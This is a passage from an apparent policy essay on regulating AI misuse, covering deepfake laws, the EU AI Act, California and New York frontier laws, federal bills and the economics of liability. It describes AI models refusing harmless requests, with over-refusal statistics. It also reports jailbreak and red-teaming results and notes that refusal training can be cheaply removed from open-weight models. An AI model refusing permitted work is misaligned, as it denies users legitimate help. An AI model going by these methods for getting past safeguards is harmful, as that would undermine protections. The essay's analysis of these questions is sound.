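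The proposal specifies whom to regulate but leaves open what the company must do. The requirements could range from only disclosing its safety tests and any dangerous abilities it discovers to undergoing inspections and obtaining licences, as nuclear power plants must. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they may disagree about how strict the requirements should be, but both think some disclosure is warranted.

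Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss two ways the approach could miss developers it should cover. A developer might split its spending among several subsidiaries so that none reached $1 billion. Courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and with so few firms involved, they would easily notice such a split. The more serious difficulty is that dangerous abilities may spread to smaller developers. If a cheap model could help somebody build a biological weapon, a law that covered only the richest companies would not be enough. Strict controls on using or possessing such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer beyond spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure.

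Company regulation would also do little about most of the misuse described so far. The nudify websites that Indicator tested probably spend far less than $1 billion on research. Ball and Ramakrishnan did not design their proposal for such businesses. They note that identity fraud and distributing child abuse images are already illegal, and accept that some rules on use may also be needed.

### What American states have been doing

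American legislators already prefer rules on use, according to a survey by ICLE in Truth on the Market. ICLE found that about three-quarters of the state bills it examined concern use, a finding it meant for the debate over whether Congress should override state AI laws. Some members of the industry want Congress to do so, while opponents fear that states would be left unable to punish harmful conduct. ICLE suggests that Congress could take over the rules on how developers design, train and evaluate models, and leave states to police fraud, impersonation, discrimination and election manipulation. Most state laws would then probably survive in some form.

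ICLE sorted the bills by whether they govern the model or its use. The result depends on how it classified bills that fit neither description well. For example, a rule that a website must filter the pictures it generates applies after training and doesn't change the model, but it still restricts how a company builds its product. ICLE calls the sorting descriptive and warns that it can't be used to predict how a court will treat any particular law. Courts look at what a law does, and a law that regulates use may still interfere unlawfully with trade between states.

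MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025) found that most of the AI laws states enacted that year addressed specific harms, and that only 26 contained broad requirements for private companies. Rice (2025), in *The State of State AI*, writes that in 2025 legislators moved away from sweeping frameworks towards narrower rules, often about transparency.

A percentage of this kind also depends on which bills the researchers include. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* analysed 276 enacted state bills connected with AI, including some budgets that paid for research. Adding many such bills to a survey would make rules on developers look rarer without any change in the law. And a count of bills doesn't measure their effect, since one law that applies to every major developer could matter more than 50 laws against particular kinds of fake.

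### California's election deepfakes

Courts can strike down rules on the use of AI, though these may seem legally safer than rules on models because states have always punished harmful conduct. *In a Big Win for Free Speech, Judge Blocks Hawaii Law* (2026), an article in the conservative magazine The Federalist, cites an official count that 26 states had laws on deceptive political media by December 2025. California passed two laws on election deepfakes in 2024, and a federal judge struck down both.

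The dispute began in July 2024, when Christopher Kohls posted a video parodying a Kamala Harris campaign advert, in which an AI imitation of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video as parody. Governor Gavin Newsom denounced it and signed the two laws in September, and Kohls sued the same day. The satirical website The Babylon Bee and Elon Musk's X later brought their own challenges.

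Assembly Bill 2655 would have required platforms to remove fakes of candidates that users reported close to an election, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Judge John Mendez ruled in August 2025 that the bill conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for most of what their users post. He held that the conflict affected the entire statute, so he could not save any part of it, according to Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025).

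Assembly Bill 2839 is closer to what supporters of use rules recommend, because it applied to people who distributed the fakes and not to the makers of AI models. It covered realistic fakes that showed a candidate doing or saying something they had not, if the fakes were reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral chances. Anyone who received such a fake could sue for damages. The bill also required satirists to label their fakes.

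In *Kohls v. Bonta* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), Mendez found that this law violated the First Amendment. It singled out speech about elections, and it punished fakes that could hurt a candidate but not fakes that could help one. A law that discriminates in this way survives only if it is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in fair elections, but not that this law was the least restrictive way to protect them. He also found the law too vague. *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, says the state could not tell the court whether his video was illegal. Mendez thought the compulsory label would "kill the joke".

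California argued that its law resembled laws against defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment allows. Mendez disagreed, and his reasons matter for other rules on AI use. Fraud requires that somebody relied on the lie and suffered an actual injury. California's law required only a reasonable likelihood of harm, including harm to a candidate's "electoral prospects", a harm nobody can measure precisely.

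The legislators left out actual injury because a candidate who proves after the election that a fake cost her votes wins her case too late. The law had to apply before anybody could show that the fake had worked, but this made it look like censorship. Hawaii had similar trouble with a law against distributing deceptive election media in reckless disregard of the risk of harm. A federal judge held it unconstitutional in January 2026, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) reports.

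California appealed in September 2025, and in March 2026 the challengers filed a brief defending the ruling on the platform law. Even if the rulings stand, they do not show that a rule on models would have done better. A law requiring image and voice generators to refuse to imitate politicians would have stopped Kohls from making his parody at all, and a court might well find that more restrictive. Minnesota's nudification law, which targets the tool, also drew a First Amendment challenge. When the harm comes from speech, American law makes it difficult to regulate either the act or the model. Bans on acts are more likely to survive a challenge when they require proof of a definite injury, as fraud law does, but then they offer little protection before the injury occurs.

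### The same argument about data

Privacy lawyers debated a version of this question before most AI developers did. Data protection law traditionally restricts every stage of handling personal data, including collecting, storing and sharing it. Phillips and colleagues describe a proposal to relax most of those limits and focus on punishing harmful uses. A 2014 White House report supported the idea, arguing that limits on collecting and keeping data would become unworkable as the amount of data grew, and that they held back useful analysis.

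Phillips and colleagues observe that bans on re-identification rest on the idea that the law can allow more data collection and sharing and rely on a penalty for misuse. Supporters of use-based AI regulation want a similar approach for models, in which developers would be free to train and release them and the law would punish people who used them to do harm.

Privacy advocates resist regulating only the use of personal data. They argue that an organisation with a large store of data has power over the people in it even before using it. Someone who holds a model capable of serious harm likewise has power over others before committing any crime, and a law that covers only use does not apply until that person acts.

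The other reason is practical. Phillips and colleagues quote a warning that use rules are hard to enforce because "the uses of data cannot always be detected". What people do with an open-weight model at home cannot always be detected either. Even the people affected by a deployer's use, such as rejected job applicants, may not know about it. Duties that depend on the use therefore need a way to reveal it, such as a public register or a requirement to tell the applicant.

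Phillips and colleagues also worry that a re-identification offence could unintentionally settle the debate over whether to regulate only the use of data. A legislature might intend only to add a penalty, but data holders could then cite it as a reason to relax their duties. A new offence of misusing AI could have the same effect if developers cited it as a reason not to require safeguards.

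## Can the law require safeguards that nobody can guarantee?

No developer can promise that its safeguards will stop every misuse, so a law that required perfect safeguards would in effect ban the model. A legislature can require safeguards without requiring that they always work, just as it requires car makers to fit brakes without making them guarantee that nobody will crash. It then has to decide what a developer owes when a safeguard fails despite the developer's efforts.

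### Four ways to write the duty

Suppose a company hosts a chatbot that is good at finding weaknesses in software. The company has trained it to refuse to help with hacking, and a filter checks each answer. A customer gets past both protections and uses what he learns to shut down a hospital's computers. Whether the company has broken the law depends on how the legislature worded the duty to provide safeguards.

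The law could require a specific technique, such as a filter on the chatbot's answers. The company had a filter, so it would have complied, even if the filter was poor. Inspectors can easily check this kind of rule, and the European rule on car immobilisers took this form and worked well. But a required filter would soon be out of date, and the company would have no legal reason to add a better one.

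A performance target sets a result and leaves the method to the company. The law might require the chatbot to resist 999 of every 1,000 attacks in a regulator's test. The attack on the hospital would not prove a violation, since the target allows for some failures. But if the chatbot resisted only 990, the company would have broken the law however hard it had tried. It is hard to find a test that predicts what criminals will do. Developers could also tune a filter to pass the test without making it much better at stopping new attacks.

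*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the American government set hazard levels for AI, each with its own required safeguards, as it already does for nuclear sites and biological laboratories. Federal agencies would have six months to publish the levels. Companies would no longer decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. Engineers know from long experience how well a sealed room or an air filter contains a germ, but nobody knows as much about AI safeguards. The agencies might therefore have to write requirements before they knew what worked.

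Under a duty of reasonable care, a court asks what a careful developer would have done, given the danger and the cost of preventing it. The company would probably not be at fault for the attack on the hospital if its protections were as good as any available, but it probably would be if it had ignored a report of the same weakness a month earlier. Companies can't be sure in advance what this duty requires, as with the "adequate" measures in the European nudification ban. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that senators were negotiating a bill of this type in September 2026. Their draft combined a duty of care for AI companies with a power to block unsafe models, and would have overridden state AI laws.

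The fourth approach requires a company to publish its own safety plan and follow it. The plan says which dangers the company will test for and what protections it will add if it finds them. After the attack on the hospital, the regulator checks whether the company did what it had promised. A government can enforce this without knowing which safeguards are best, which helps a lot when most of the experts work for the companies. But a company can make the plan easy to comply with by promising little. A legislature can limit this problem by specifying what the plan must contain or by having an outsider judge whether it is good enough.

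### What Europe, California and New York chose

California first tried a standard of reasonable care in Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take such care to avoid an unreasonable risk that a model would cause or materially enable mass casualties or comparable harm. They would also have needed a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be equally dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

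Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended an approach they called "trust but verify". The legislature followed it in Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Since January 2026, the law has applied to "frontier" models, the most advanced ones, which it identifies by the same threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does to reduce the danger and how it checks that its measures are adequate.

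Senate Bill 53 does not require those measures to succeed. If the chatbot company followed its framework, the attack on the hospital would not in itself be a violation. The company might have to report the incident to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. It would break the law if it had skipped a test promised in its framework or made a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

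Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend this caution. They write that lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait leave the public exposed. Senate Bill 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules later. Companies choose their own practices and disclose the reasoning, and public bodies check their claims. But Ziosi and colleagues also write that California still needs more capacity to evaluate models and to make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents. Until it does this, the state will rely more on what companies claim than on its own checks.

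The legislature's original version of New York's RAISE Act would have forbidden a developer to release a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that dropped this prohibition and brought the text close to California's. Instead, from January 2027, large developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has since passed a law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports an emerging consensus on the same approach.

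The European Union requires more. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to test it, including by attacking it, and to "assess and mitigate" its systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The article doesn't specify which techniques to use or what success rate they must reach.

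A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. A signatory writes a framework that defines levels of risk and states in advance which of them it will accept. The framework must cover at least four dangers:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
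- help with cyberattacks;
- humans losing control of the model;
- manipulation of people on a large scale.

The company may release a model only if it judges these risks acceptable, after allowing for uncertainty. Otherwise, it must strengthen the safeguards or hold the model back. The code suggests measures, such as filtering training data and releasing a model in stages, but the company chooses among them. The measures it chooses must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them.

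So a European company also writes its own plan, but the regulator can question whether the plan is good enough. Companies submit their frameworks and risk reports to the Commission's AI Office. If an evaluation raises serious and well-founded concerns, the Commission can require more safeguards, restrict the model or recall it. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the hospital case, the Commission could accept that the company had followed its framework and still require it to do more.

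### Three proposals in Congress

Congress has passed no comparable law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals its members had put forward by early December 2026. Under each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in who decides whether a company's safeguards are good enough.

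Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the closest to the state laws. It grew out of a June 2026 draft that would have required large developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Democrats and three Republicans as sponsors of the version introduced in July. Trahan has since revised it, and her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, is not formally a sponsor of the new bill.

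The July version would have placed heavier duties on bigger companies, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A developer with revenue above $50 million that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would have had to publish a framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. One that had spent at least $10 billion, with revenue above $5 billion, would also have had to hire an independent, government-licensed verification organisation. The auditor would have checked whether the company followed its framework, while the verifier would have judged whether its safeguards reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The main gap in a law that only makes companies publish and follow a framework is that they can comply with a weak one, and the verifier would have closed that gap for the largest companies.

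The definition of "acceptable" is a weak point. The July bill required enough protection "to ensure a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk". Taken literally, this would let a very useful model carry a greater risk of mass deaths than a less useful one. And much of the evidence about benefits would come from the company that hoped to sell the model.

Supporters of the bill prefer verifiers to fixed rules because the technology changes so quickly. In *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes such verifiers, argues that AI is hard to measure and that writing perfect rules and never changing them won't work. He wants verifiers to compete with one another and be accountable for results. But companies would choose their verifier, so a lenient one might win more business. The July bill addressed this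 with government licences for verifiers and a yearly official report on whether they were independent of the industry.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Like FRONTIER, the MONITOR Act would rely on independent organisations to verify models. A licence settles whether safeguards are adequate before the model is released. If a safeguard later failed, the developer could point out that the government had approved it, unless the licence also required the developer to keep the safeguard up to date.

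The value of an approval also depends on the people who give it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says of another plan for checks before release that the responsible agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every new frontier model before the requirement could be effective. It adds that, with only about five frontier developers, government assessments might be faster and more independent than those from a private market built from nothing.

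The SAFE AI Act takes that route. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline in November and then a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, which could include performance targets. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, so a company whose agent broke into a stranger's computer could not escape liability by showing that nobody had intended the break-in. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes the proposal as a floor for state laws.

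The regulator could also limit how fast frontier models' abilities grow and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research, and they call the bill the strongest of the three. Their main criticism is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

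| Law or proposal | Main duty | Who judges the safeguards | If a safeguard fails despite effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Assess and mitigate systemic risks; follow a framework | The company first, then the Commission | Report it; the Commission can require more |
| California, Senate Bill 53 | Publish a framework and follow it | The company | Report serious incidents; no violation if the company kept to its framework |
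| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Publish a framework and follow it | The company | Much as in California, with a shorter deadline |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Publish a framework and follow it; audits | Independent verifiers, for the largest companies | Report it; an emergency order is possible if the danger is imminent |
| MONITOR Act | Get approval before release | The government, relying on independent verifiers | The government can block a dangerous model |
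| SAFE AI Act, draft | Meet government standards | Government evaluators inside the company | Liability for the model's unintended actions against others |

Meanwhile, a White House body called the SI Force has acted without a statute, giving frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### How much harder do safeguards make misuse?

Laws like these are worthwhile only if imperfect safeguards do some good. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, looks for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods of getting a model to answer a wide range of forbidden questions. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the Institute said it had found one for every system it tested, but that finding them had become much harder in some cases. Its experts took about 10 minutes to get one model to help with biological misuse, and more than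 seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, to do the same with another model released six months later.

That comparison covers only two models and the kind of misuse that developers have worked hardest to prevent. The Institute found that protection varied greatly between companies and types of request, and that more capable models were not reliably better protected. A regulator therefore can't assume that safeguards will automatically improve as models become more capable.

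A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break would stop most curious teenagers, but not a hostile government. If the first attacker shares his method, others won't need to spend that time. How much the delay helps depends on whether the developer notices the attack and fixes the weakness before the method spreads. In February 2026, researchers at the Institute reported an automated attack that worked against filters from both Anthropic and OpenAI. It needed a huge number of requests, many of which the filters flagged. A company that only blocked each flagged request would have missed the attack, but it could have stopped it by also watching for accounts with many flags.

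Anthropic has published the most detailed figures of any developer. Its researchers Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a pair of filters that check requests and answers for help with weapons in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Across 10,000 artificially generated attacks on one of the company's models, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In an earlier trial of a prototype, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to find a universal jailbreak, for rewards of up to $15,000, and none succeeded.

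Anthropic then invited the public to attack the improved version. Within a week, four of the 339 participants had passed all eight stages of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The filter had stopped over 95% of attacks in a fixed test, so a law that set its performance target by that test would have given false assurance. A better target might measure effort, for example by requiring that skilled testers fail to find a universal jailbreak within a certain number of hours. The regulator would have to decide who counts as skilled and raise the number of hours as attackers improved.

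The experiments measured how long people took to get forbidden answers, but not how many of them could or would have used those answers to hurt anyone. The best evidence on whether safeguards prevent crime still comes from other technologies, such as the car immobiliser.

### Harmless requests that safeguards refuse

Developers can always make a filter stricter, but it will then refuse more requests from honest users. In 2023 researchers asked one of Meta's Llama 2 models a set of safe questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. The model refused 38% of them outright.

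Newer safeguards refuse far fewer harmless requests. Anthropic's prototype had resisted every attempt at a universal jailbreak partly because it refused so many requests, including many harmless ones. In a sample of real conversations, the improved version raised the refusal rate by an estimated 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. It also increased computation by 23.7%. A later version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needed far less computation.

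An average like that can be low even if a few people are refused very often. If one request in 2,000 came from a virologist, a filter that refused every virologist and nobody else would have the same 0.05% rate. The mistakes probably fall mostly on people whose work resembles an attack, such as vaccine researchers and the engineers who look for weaknesses in hospital computers. Refusing to help them may weaken the defences that would limit the damage when the safeguard fails.

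Developers have begun to exempt vetted customers from some restrictions. A laboratory with an official address and a compliance department can easily pass the vetting. Independent researchers may find it much harder, as they did when they asked technology companies for permission to test products.

The laws could make this problem worse, because they mostly penalize one kind of mistake. A company may face a penalty for breaking its promises about dangerous requests, but none for refusing harmless requests from a thousand biologists. Legislators could balance the incentives by requiring companies to publish how often they refuse harmless requests, with separate figures for fields such as medicine and computer security. This would take little extra work, since developers already measure refusals when they tune their filters.

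### Open-weight models and the months of delay

Most of these safeguards stop working once anyone can download the model. Filters and account monitoring stay on the developer's servers, and users can undo refusal training. In 2023 researchers did this to a large Llama 2 model for less than $200. The European Commission can recall a model, which would stop further official distribution, but existing copies would continue to work.

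European law imposes duties on systemic risk on providers of the most capable models, even when the weights are open. But under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if the change takes more than a third of the original training computation, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

The best open-weight models are not far behind the closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six. The research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7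 months behind on cyber* (2026).

Given these figures, a safeguard mandate only delays the misuse of a new ability. Suppose that in January a closed model becomes the first able to guide an amateur through an attack on a hospital's computers. The law requires its developer to add safeguards, which stop most amateurs. If open-weight models are seven months behind, one with the same ability appears in August, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it without safeguards. The law has protected the hospital from that ability for seven months. With a lag of three months, the protection would end in April.

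The estimate is rough because benchmark scores may not match the skills an attacker needs, and an average lag can hide a longer one for a particular ability. The largest open-weight models also need expensive servers, so some offenders would have to wait until smaller models caught up or find a company willing to host a large one without restrictions. The law could lengthen the delay by requiring companies that host these models to monitor for misuse. It could also forbid domestic developers to release dangerous models openly, but the best open-weight models come from China. The July version of FRONTIER defined "developer" broadly enough to include foreign companies that do business with Americans, though enforcing a penalty against a company with few assets in the United States would be much harder.

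One could conclude from the short lag that mandates are futile, because a criminal can wait for the open-weight version. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argue that policies to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands will fail, because the knowledge is widespread and the cost of training a model with any given ability keeps falling. They prefer defences outside the model, as in their essay on phishing. Strict safeguards may also drive honest customers, such as the refused virologist, to foreign models with fewer safeguards, and developers who obey the law may lose business.

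Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), agrees that nobody can contain a dangerous ability permanently, but she draws the opposite conclusion, that a delay is worth having. She calls the time between the ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", which society can use to prepare. In the hospital example, the software suppliers could use the closed model to find and fix the weaknesses before August. As long as closed models stay ahead, each new ability brings another buffer.

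The right conclusion depends partly on whether anyone can use the time. Seven months is enough to write a software patch, though many hospitals would be slow to install it. It is probably too short to develop and stockpile a new vaccine, but even a few months' delay would be valuable if a biological attack could kill millions. For fake nudes the period has already ended, since open-weight image models have been able to make them for years. A mandate can still make those pictures less convenient to produce, as the European ban on nudification tries to do, but it can't prevent people from being able to make them.

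The futility argument also depends on most offenders taking the trouble to switch. Evidence from car theft and websites that sell cyberattacks suggests that many won't, especially casual offenders. And if Anthropic's latest figures are typical, a good filter burdens honest users little on average, so even a short delay may justify it. The case for mandates is much weaker if they are burdensome, or if governments treat the delay as a solution and do nothing with the time it gives them.

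How soon the law takes effect matters for the same reason. The SAFE AI Act's 18-month wait is several times the current lag between closed and open-weight models. If that lag holds, open-weight models will be able to do everything today's closed models can long before most of the bill's measures begin.

### Removing the knowledge before training

A developer could also try to make an open-weight model that lacks dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, all small by current standards, with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers each. For some, they first filtered documents related to biological threats out of the training data. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

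The filtered models contained much less knowledge of the forbidden topics and did about as well as the others on unrelated tasks. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this retraining far better than models whose developers had added protection only after training. Filtering therefore improves on refusal training, which leaves the knowledge in the model, so an attacker only has to make it available again.

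But a filtered model can still use the dangerous information its developer left out if a user pastes in a scientific paper or connects the model to a search engine. A larger model might also work out some of the missing facts from the rest of its training. Filtering also suits some dangers better than others. Much of the knowledge needed for a biological weapon is specialised, so a developer can remove it and leave most of science intact. But finding weaknesses in a program takes much the same skill as writing a good one, so filtering out that skill would ruin the model as a programming assistant.

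Anthropic (2025) reported a more modest result from filtering information about weapons. The filter reduced a model's above-chance accuracy on questions about weapons by about a third, without significantly harming its other abilities. That may not stop a determined person, who can look up what the model doesn't know.

A law could leave the method to developers but require them to test open-weight models as an attacker would use them. OpenAI did this voluntarily before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained a version to refuse nothing and to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. That version did worse than o3, OpenAI's closed model at the time, and added only slightly to the biological abilities that existing open-weight models already offered. OpenAI counted these results as one reason to release the models.

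Any of the four kinds of duty could include such a test. A state with a publish-and-follow law could require it in every framework, and a licensing authority could make approval depend on the result. But the comparison with existing open-weight models has a flaw as a legal standard. If each developer may release a model slightly more dangerous than the last one, the permitted danger can rise a little with every release without any developer breaking the rule. A fixed limit on what the unprotected model can do would prevent this, although a developer outside the law's reach could still exceed it.

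## When is punishment after the harm not enough?

Safeguards cost developers money and turn away some honest users, so legislators need a way to tell when to require them and when the state can wait and punish whoever does the harm. The economist Steven Shavell worked out a test for a very similar choice in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), which compares making people pay for harm after they cause it (liability) with making them take precautions beforehand (regulation).

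### Shavell's test

The better choice depends on four things:

- **Knowledge.** If a factory owner understands a danger better than the state does, it makes sense to let him choose the precautions and pay for any harm. If the state knows more, it can set the rules itself.
- **Ability to pay.** Someone who owns $100,000 has no more to fear from a lawsuit for $500 million than from one for $100,000.
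- **The chance of escaping a lawsuit.** People take less care if nobody is likely to trace the harm to them or prove it.
- **Running costs.** Liability costs little until harm occurs, but each case is then expensive. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, cites estimates that lawyers, courts and the parties' own time cost a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Regulation costs money every year, even if nothing goes wrong.

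Shavell wrote mainly about accidents, where the person who causes the harm can usually also prevent it. Misuse of AI often involves both a person who does the harm, such as a swindler, and a developer who can make it harder to do. A ban on fraud may therefore give the swindler a reason to stop without giving the developer any reason to help prevent it.

### A $3 million safeguard

Suppose a developer runs a model that somebody could use to cause $500 million of damage. Using it that way is a crime, but there is still a 2% chance each year that somebody will. A safeguard costing $3 million a year would cut that chance to 0.5%. Expected damage would fall from $10 million a year to $2.5 million, so the safeguard would save more than twice what it costs.

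The likely misuser has $100,000 and a 30% chance of being caught, so his expected payment is $30,000, or 0.006% of the damage. In theory, courts can make up for offenders who escape by making those who are caught pay more. Shavell's formula divides the harm by the chance of having to pay, which here gives about $1.7 billion. The misuser can't pay that, and catching him every time would only raise his expected payment to $100,000.

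A law that punishes only the misuser gives the developer no financial reason to buy the safeguard, because the developer would be spending $3 million a year to prevent losses that fall on other people. Some developers would buy it anyway, out of conscience or to protect their reputation, but the rest would not, even though the safeguard is worthwhile.

These figures understate the strength of the ban, because an offender with no money can still face years in prison. Better enforcement could also deter more offenders, leaving less harm for the safeguard to prevent. But if the safeguard still stopped three-quarters of the remaining cases, it would be worth at least $3 million unless enforcement prevented more than 60% of all cases. That would be hard to achieve while seven in ten offenders escape punishment, because the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity.

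Suing the developer might work better. If the developer were sure to pay for the whole $500 million, the safeguard would save it $7.5 million a year, so the developer would buy the safeguard. But if victims could prove their case only 30% of the time, the saving would fall to $2.25 million, less than the safeguard costs. For the safeguard to be worth buying, the developer would need to face at least a 40% chance of having to pay. It would also need at least $200 million in assets, because it can't lose more than it owns.

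A law requiring the safeguard avoids both problems, but it relies on the regulator's estimates. If the safeguard actually cut the risk only from 2% to 1.5%, it would save $2.5 million a year and cost $3 million. The developer might have known this when the regulator did not.

The result reverses for small harms that are easy to trace. Suppose 500 customers a year each use a model to cheat somebody out of $2,000. The total loss is $1 million, so even a perfect safeguard would cost three times what it saved. Each customer has a verified account, $100,000 in the bank and a 90% chance of being caught. Damages of about $2,222 would make his expected payment equal to the $2,000 he hopes to gain, and adding a modest fine would make cheating unprofitable on average. Here the state can enforce the law against fraud without requiring a safeguard in the model.

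### Five harms compared

Figures for real harms are rarely this precise. The chance of getting caught is uncertain for most of the offences below, so the comparison relies on reasoning about how each one works.

| Harm | Can the offender pay for it? | Is he likely to be caught? | Who else could prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Often for one victim, rarely for thousands | Victims usually notice, but the swindler may be abroad | Banks, email companies, the host of the model |
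| Re-identification | Usually, if he exposes only one person | Rarely | The data holder |
| Intimate images | Partly, though money cannot undo the humiliation | Often if the victim knows him, seldom otherwise | The provider of the image generator |
| Hacking | Rarely, if he shuts down something important | Victims may notice, but tracing him is hard | Software suppliers, the target, the host of the model |
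| Biological weapons | No | Perhaps, but too late | Developers, suppliers of biological materials |

Punishment alone comes closest to being enough for fraud, because the loss is in money, which a court can measure and order the swindler to repay. A model cannot distinguish a swindler's emails from honest ones, so making it refuse them would mean refusing many honest customers too. But a swindler abroad who cheats thousands of people is hard to sue and cannot repay them all. In such cases, monitoring by the company that hosts the model is probably worthwhile.

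The test favours duties on the data holder, with a ban on re-identification as an addition. The main advantage of liability is that it uses what victims know, but victims of re-identification rarely find out about it. The data holder is easy to find and can often reduce the risk with little effort, as Lambeth council could have done with its badly redacted file. On the other side, re-identification usually does much less damage per case than a large fraud, which might favour a ban on the act instead.

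For intimate images, whether punishment after the harm is enough depends on who made them. Korean police have caught hundreds of teenagers like the schoolboy who posts a fake nude of a classmate, and who is fairly easy to identify, but an anonymous stranger on 4chan is harder to find. A company that runs an image generator can block many requests from both, though this would slightly inconvenience users who want lawful nudes. Lawmakers therefore have good reason to use both a ban and a safeguard mandate, but the mandate would not stop a stranger who uses an open-weight model at home.

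Hacking ranges from a teenager changing his school grades to an attack that closes hospitals. Punishment may be enough for the teenager, but people who attack hospitals are often hard to trace and could never pay for the damage, so precautions matter much more. The model may not be the best place for those precautions, because the engineers who protect hospitals need its help to find the same weaknesses that attackers look for. A regulator might achieve more by requiring prompt repairs to hospital software, while asking developers of the most capable models to check who is using them to find such weaknesses.

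Punishment after the harm is most clearly inadequate for biological weapons. An attack could kill more people than any offender or developer could compensate for, and someone willing to carry it out may not fear prison. Governments may also know things about weapons that they cannot share with every developer, which weakens the usual argument for leaving precautions to private companies. Even a small reduction in the chance of such an attack could justify the inconvenience that strict safeguards cause some biologists.

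*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concludes that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack knowledge and liability gives people who may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay too little incentive to prevent harm.

### Making the developer pay

When offenders cannot pay, courts could hold liable someone who has some control over them, such as a company that hosts a model. Under strict liability, the company would pay for any harm its model caused, however careful it had been. Under negligence, it would pay only if it had taken less care than it should have.

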